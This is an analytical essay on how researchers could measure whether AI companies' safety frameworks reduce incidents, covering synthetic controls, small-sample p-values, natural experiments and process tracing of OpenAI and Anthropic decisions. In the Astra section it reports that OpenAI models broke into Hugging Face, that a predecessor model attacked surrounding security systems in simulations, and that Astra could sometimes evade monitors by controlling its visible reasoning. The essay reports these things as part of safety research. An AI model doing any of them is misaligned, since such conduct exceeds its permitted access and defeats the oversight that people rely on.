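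A synthetic control is a weighted average of non-adopters, meant to resemble the adopter more closely than any one of them does. Suppose an adopter had eight incidents a year before its framework, while two non-adopters had four and ten. Giving the first non-adopter a weight of one third and the second two thirds also produces an average of eight. If the non-adopters later have three and nine incidents a year, the same weights give seven. If the adopter then has five, the estimated effect is two fewer incidents a year. In practice, researchers match on many years of data and several characteristics.

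This method works badly for the companies that matter most. If the adopter had started with twelve incidents, no weighted average of non-adopters with four and ten could have matched it. The developers of the most capable models are likely to fall outside the range of the non-adopters in the same way, and nearly all of their closest rivals have frameworks too. The non-adopters may also have copied the adopter's safeguards, which would make the estimated effect too small.

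### Higher and lower fidelity in the same organisation

A researcher can avoid comparing different companies by testing whether the same company has fewer incidents when it follows its framework more closely. Guerbaai, DeGeest and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the implementation fidelity to a successful nurse-led model (INTERCARE)*, did something similar with eleven Swiss nursing homes that used a nurse-led programme to reduce unplanned transfers to hospital. They scored each home's fidelity at four points, from before the programme until nine months after it ended.

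Higher fidelity was associated with 35 per cent lower odds of a transfer, although the confidence interval ran from 1 to 57 per cent. The strongest association was with advance care planning, in which staff record what residents want to happen if they become seriously ill. This is plausible because one of the questions was whether the resident wanted to go to hospital. However, the information for two of the four scores came mainly from the nurse running the programme in each home.

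Comparing an organisation with itself over time doesn't remove other influences that change over the same period. A nursing home that lost several nurses might both neglect the programme and send more residents to hospital. Similarly, an AI company racing a rival might both neglect its framework and have worse safety outcomes. A researcher would need records of deadlines, staffing and the size of each release to separate these influences from the framework's effect. The company's fidelity to its framework also has to vary between quarters, or there is nothing to compare.

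### How much twelve companies can show

With very few companies, even a perfect result may not be convincing. Suppose each of three adopters has fewer incidents than any of three non-adopters. There are 20 ways to choose three adopters from six companies, and only one gives this result. If adoption made no difference and every choice was equally likely, the probability of this result would be 1/20, or 5 per cent, which is the lowest one-sided p-value possible with these group sizes. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that frameworks do harm, would give 10 per cent.

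With six companies in each group, there are 924 ways to divide the twelve into adopters and non-adopters, so the lowest possible p-value is about 0.1 per cent. Even if adopters did worse than non-adopters in seven of the 36 one-to-one comparisons, the p-value would still be just under 5 per cent (43/924). The calculation treats adoption as if it were randomly assigned, so it can make chance an unlikely explanation but does not account for self-selection.

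A synthetic control for a single company also can't produce a very small p-value when there are few companies to compare it with. Researchers usually test the estimated effect by treating each of the other companies in turn as the adopter and counting how often the apparent effect is at least as large as the real adopter's. With eleven other companies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/12, or about 8 per cent.

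Counting models instead of companies seems to give a much larger sample. But models from one company share staff, code and safeguards, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated models. The standard correction is:

effective number = number of models ÷ [1 + (models per company − 1) × correlation]

The correlation measures how alike models from the same company are, with 0 meaning unrelated and 1 meaning identical. At a correlation of 0.5, ten models from each of twelve companies provide as much information as about 22 independent models (120 ÷ 5.5). Collecting a hundred models from each company would raise that number only to 24. At a correlation of 0.1, the original 120 models would provide as much information as 63 independent models. Nobody has good estimates of these correlations for AI incidents, so a study should report its results under several assumed values.

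### California's law and the EU Code

New laws can create natural experiments, in which something outside a company's control changes its obligations on a known date. California's law makes a poor natural experiment because it took effect for every large developer on the same day, 1 January 2026, which left no similar American company as a comparison. A researcher could compare developers just above and just below the law's thresholds for computing power and revenue, but that would require dozens of companies near the thresholds.

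Most of the largest developers also had frameworks already, and they had months to prepare for the law. Much else then changed in the same year:

- Models became more capable, and companies discovered break-ins at outside organisations.
- Anthropic rewrote its policy in February.
- Six companies signed the White House accord in September.
- Illinois enacted a similar law, and OpenAI agreed to embedded assessments.

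Singer and colleagues write in the Carnegie Endowment's study of the law that risks that were hypothetical when California passed it had been documented within a year. A simple before-and-after count of documented risks would therefore make the law look harmful.

GovAI notes that the law requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. These could eventually form a useful series, but they can't provide a baseline because they begin with the law. Archived frameworks exist from before and after the law, so a researcher could use them to test whether companies made their promises more or less exact once breaking one could lead to a fine. This would measure the law's effect on the documents, but not on safety.

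The EU's Code of Practice allows a comparison because some companies have not signed it. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index signed the Code's safety chapter: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral. Their average index score in summer 2026 was 1.59, compared with 0.89 for Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Of the 126 ways to choose five companies from nine, 15 give a gap at least this large, so the p-value is 12 per cent.

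A lower p-value would not have helped much in estimating the effect of signing the Code. Three of the four non-signatories are Chinese, so the comparison is largely one between Western and Chinese developers. The companies also chose whether to sign, and there is no comparable score for all nine from before the Code. The AI Act's duties apply to non-signatories too, which could shrink the difference that signing makes.

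### OpenAI's Astra and the "Critical" threshold

A company that crosses its own threshold offers a more direct test, because its framework then requires something it did not require the day before. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the resulting slowdown in Astra's release as a requirement of OpenAI's framework.

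But OpenAI was already responding to another event. Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, though Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events and rapid progress in the company's research as reasons for tightening safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, links a pause in training only to the Hugging Face incident.

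| What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|
| Paused some use of its frontier models in research clusters | The Hugging Face incident |
| Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Both events in the August account, the incident in the September one |
| Put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August | To establish stricter safety and security requirements |
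| Paused Astra work that did not meet tighter security controls | Astra's possible "Critical" rating |
| Monitored all use of Astra with tools, beyond training and tests | Astra's possible "Critical" rating |

The last two rows are the most likely to show an effect of the framework. OpenAI had published the framework long before it tested Astra, and it acted as soon as it decided it could not rule out the rating. Even here, the incident might have led OpenAI to take some of the same steps. It also applied its strictest security requirements to all other hacking-related work, which suggests that Astra's rating was not the only reason for them.

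Results for the finished model are even harder to attribute. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of tests that used tricks to get hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based partly on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. These improvements are large, but the two models were trained differently, and Astra incorporated lessons from the incident.

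Astra also got worse in one respect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at Astra's release on 3 September, reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its visible reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. A researcher who measured only refusals would have missed this.

### What a researcher could randomise

Regulators are unlikely to decide by lottery which companies must adopt a framework, but smaller decisions are easier to randomise, as the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat showed.

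A company can randomize the order in which its teams adopt a new practice. Suppose it wants twelve product teams to use a new checklist before each update but can train only one team a week. If it draws lots, a researcher can compare teams that have started with teams that are still waiting, and every team gets the checklist in the end. Companies often have to introduce things gradually anyway, but they shouldn't delay an urgent safeguard for the sake of an experiment.

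Reviewers could also choose the dates of their visits at random. This would make it harder for staff to prepare, and a researcher could use automatic logs to see whether practice improves after a review and how long any improvement lasts. Or a company could give a randomly chosen half of its teams regular feedback on their fidelity to the framework, and give it to the rest six months later.

Randomising start dates also helps when there are few companies. If three companies each draw a starting month at random from the same ten months, there are 1,000 equally likely schedules. The lowest possible p-value is then 0.1 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when six companies are randomly split into two groups of three. The effect would still have to be large enough to stand out from ordinary monthly variation.

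Medical trials suggest how large an improvement to expect. In 2004 Jeremy Grimshaw and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of ways to get clinicians to follow guidelines. The median improvement in compliance was 14.1 percentage points for reminders, 8.1 for educational materials, 7.0 for audit and feedback, and 6.0 for programmes that combined several methods with visits to clinicians. Some of these medians came from only a few trials.

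Audit and feedback means measuring what clinicians do and showing them the results, which is close to what a compliance review could do for an AI company. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* reports that a 2003 review found a median improvement of 7 points. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* reports a median of 4.3 points from a later review of 140 randomised trials. The middle half of the results ranged from 0.5 to 16 points, and about a quarter of the programmes had no effect or a negative one. Feedback worked better when compliance was low to begin with, when the feedback came from a supervisor or colleague, when people received it more than once and both in writing and in person, and when it included targets and a plan.

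An improvement of 4.3 percentage points is hard to detect. If staff complete a step 70 per cent of the time, a study needs about 1,700 occasions in each group to distinguish that from 74.3 per cent. To detect an improvement of 16 points, it would need about 100 in each group. Both figures assume that the occasions are independent, so a real study would need more. A company might have that many software changes or requests to exempt a customer from a filter, but never that many major releases.

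These experiments would measure the effect of reviews, feedback or a particular safeguard, not of having a framework. The outcome would mostly be fidelity, and the sepsis studies are a warning that better compliance does not always save lives.

### Tracing one decision

Process tracing is a method for finding out why a particular decision was made. A researcher lists the possible explanations, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for that evidence. The method needs no comparison group, so it suits a field with a dozen companies.

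Evidence is most useful when one explanation makes it much more likely than another does. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a framework caused a safeguard or that the company would have built it anyway. A planning document that cites the framework to justify the safeguard's cost might turn up 40 per cent of the time if the framework was the cause, and 4 per cent of the time if it wasn't. Finding such a document raises the probability that the framework was the cause from 50 to 91 per cent (0.40 ÷ 0.44), while failing to find one lowers it only to 38 per cent (0.60 ÷ 1.56).

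In its February 2026 assessment of its policy, Anthropic said the policy had given it a reason to develop stronger safeguards. Its main example was AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections meant largely to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons. To meet this standard, Anthropic built increasingly accurate classifiers to screen users' requests and the model's answers. It activated the safeguards in May 2025.

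The timing is consistent with the policy having caused the safeguards, because Anthropic wrote the requirement before it turned them on. GovAI's researchers add that when Karnofsky explained the rewrite, he stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections took. A company is less likely to make a large effort unless a rule would otherwise block its next launch. But Anthropic also describes the burden on its operations as reasonable, and a company worried about biological weapons might have built classifiers without any policy. OpenAI announced stronger protections against biological misuse in June 2025, which could reflect its own framework or a concern both companies shared.

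It is therefore plausible that the policy led Anthropic to build these safeguards sooner or better, but Anthropic's account alone can't establish this. The company wrote the account while defending a major rewrite of the policy, although it also admitted that other parts of its plan had failed. Dated budgets, launch plans and minutes would be much stronger evidence, especially if they showed that managers had delayed a model because the safeguards weren't ready.

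Anthropic also credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, which they did within months. But all three companies may have been responding to the same influences, since METR had proposed the idea before any of them acted and governments were asking all of them for commitments. If Anthropic is right, part of its policy's benefit occurred at rival companies, and any study that used those rivals as a comparison group would miss it.

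In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners for defensive work. The reason it gave was the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The restriction is weaker evidence of a safety framework's effect than it first appears, because Anthropic stated in a footnote to the model's system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Version 3.0 of the policy no longer mentioned cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed only as a capability under assessment.

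This statement is fairly credible because Anthropic would have gained by crediting its policy. It rules out the simplest explanation, that a rule forced the restriction. The policy might still have helped indirectly, for instance by building up the teams that tested the model, but the system card contains no evidence of this. For the first time, Anthropic also held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use of the model, citing concern about the model's abilities. The policy's clearest effect in this case was on disclosure, since it required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the model's risks.

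The case also weakens Anthropic's claim about its 2025 safeguards. The company restricted a dangerous model in 2026 without a rule requiring it, so it might have protected against biological weapons without one too. OpenAI's framework had a threshold for hacking and Anthropic's did not, yet Anthropic restricted Mythos more tightly than OpenAI restricted Astra. OpenAI released Astra widely, with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities, less than four weeks after announcing that the model might be "Critical". The comparison shows that a company can act cautiously without a threshold, but two models released five months apart are too little evidence to conclude that thresholds are useless.

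### How companies responded to outside findings

Researchers can apply a simple form of process tracing to many decisions at once. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues examined whether companies act on problems that outsiders find. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

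They classed 211 of these as adverse, meaning the finding concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a safety hazard by the standards of companies' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

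Companies had done this for 25 of the 179 findings, or 14 per cent. Casper, Singh and colleagues found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 per cent, but only one case involved binding action.

The 14 per cent figure is a minimum, because a company that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced the fix without saying who found the problem, would count as not having responded. Companies may have good reasons for silence, since describing a fix can help attackers. Some of the credited responses may also have been under way before the outside report, so even an explicit link doesn't prove that the finding caused the change.

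The sample is also likely to contain more findings about how models behave than about controls inside the company, because most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). There is no comparable count of problems found by companies' own staff, so we can't tell whether companies ignore outsiders in particular or are slow to fix everything.

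Casper, Singh and colleagues recommend formal procedures for response and follow-up, like those regulators use in industries such as drugs and transport. If these procedures required a company to record each finding, the company's decision and the date of any fix, researchers could also distinguish the problems it ignored from those it fixed without saying so.
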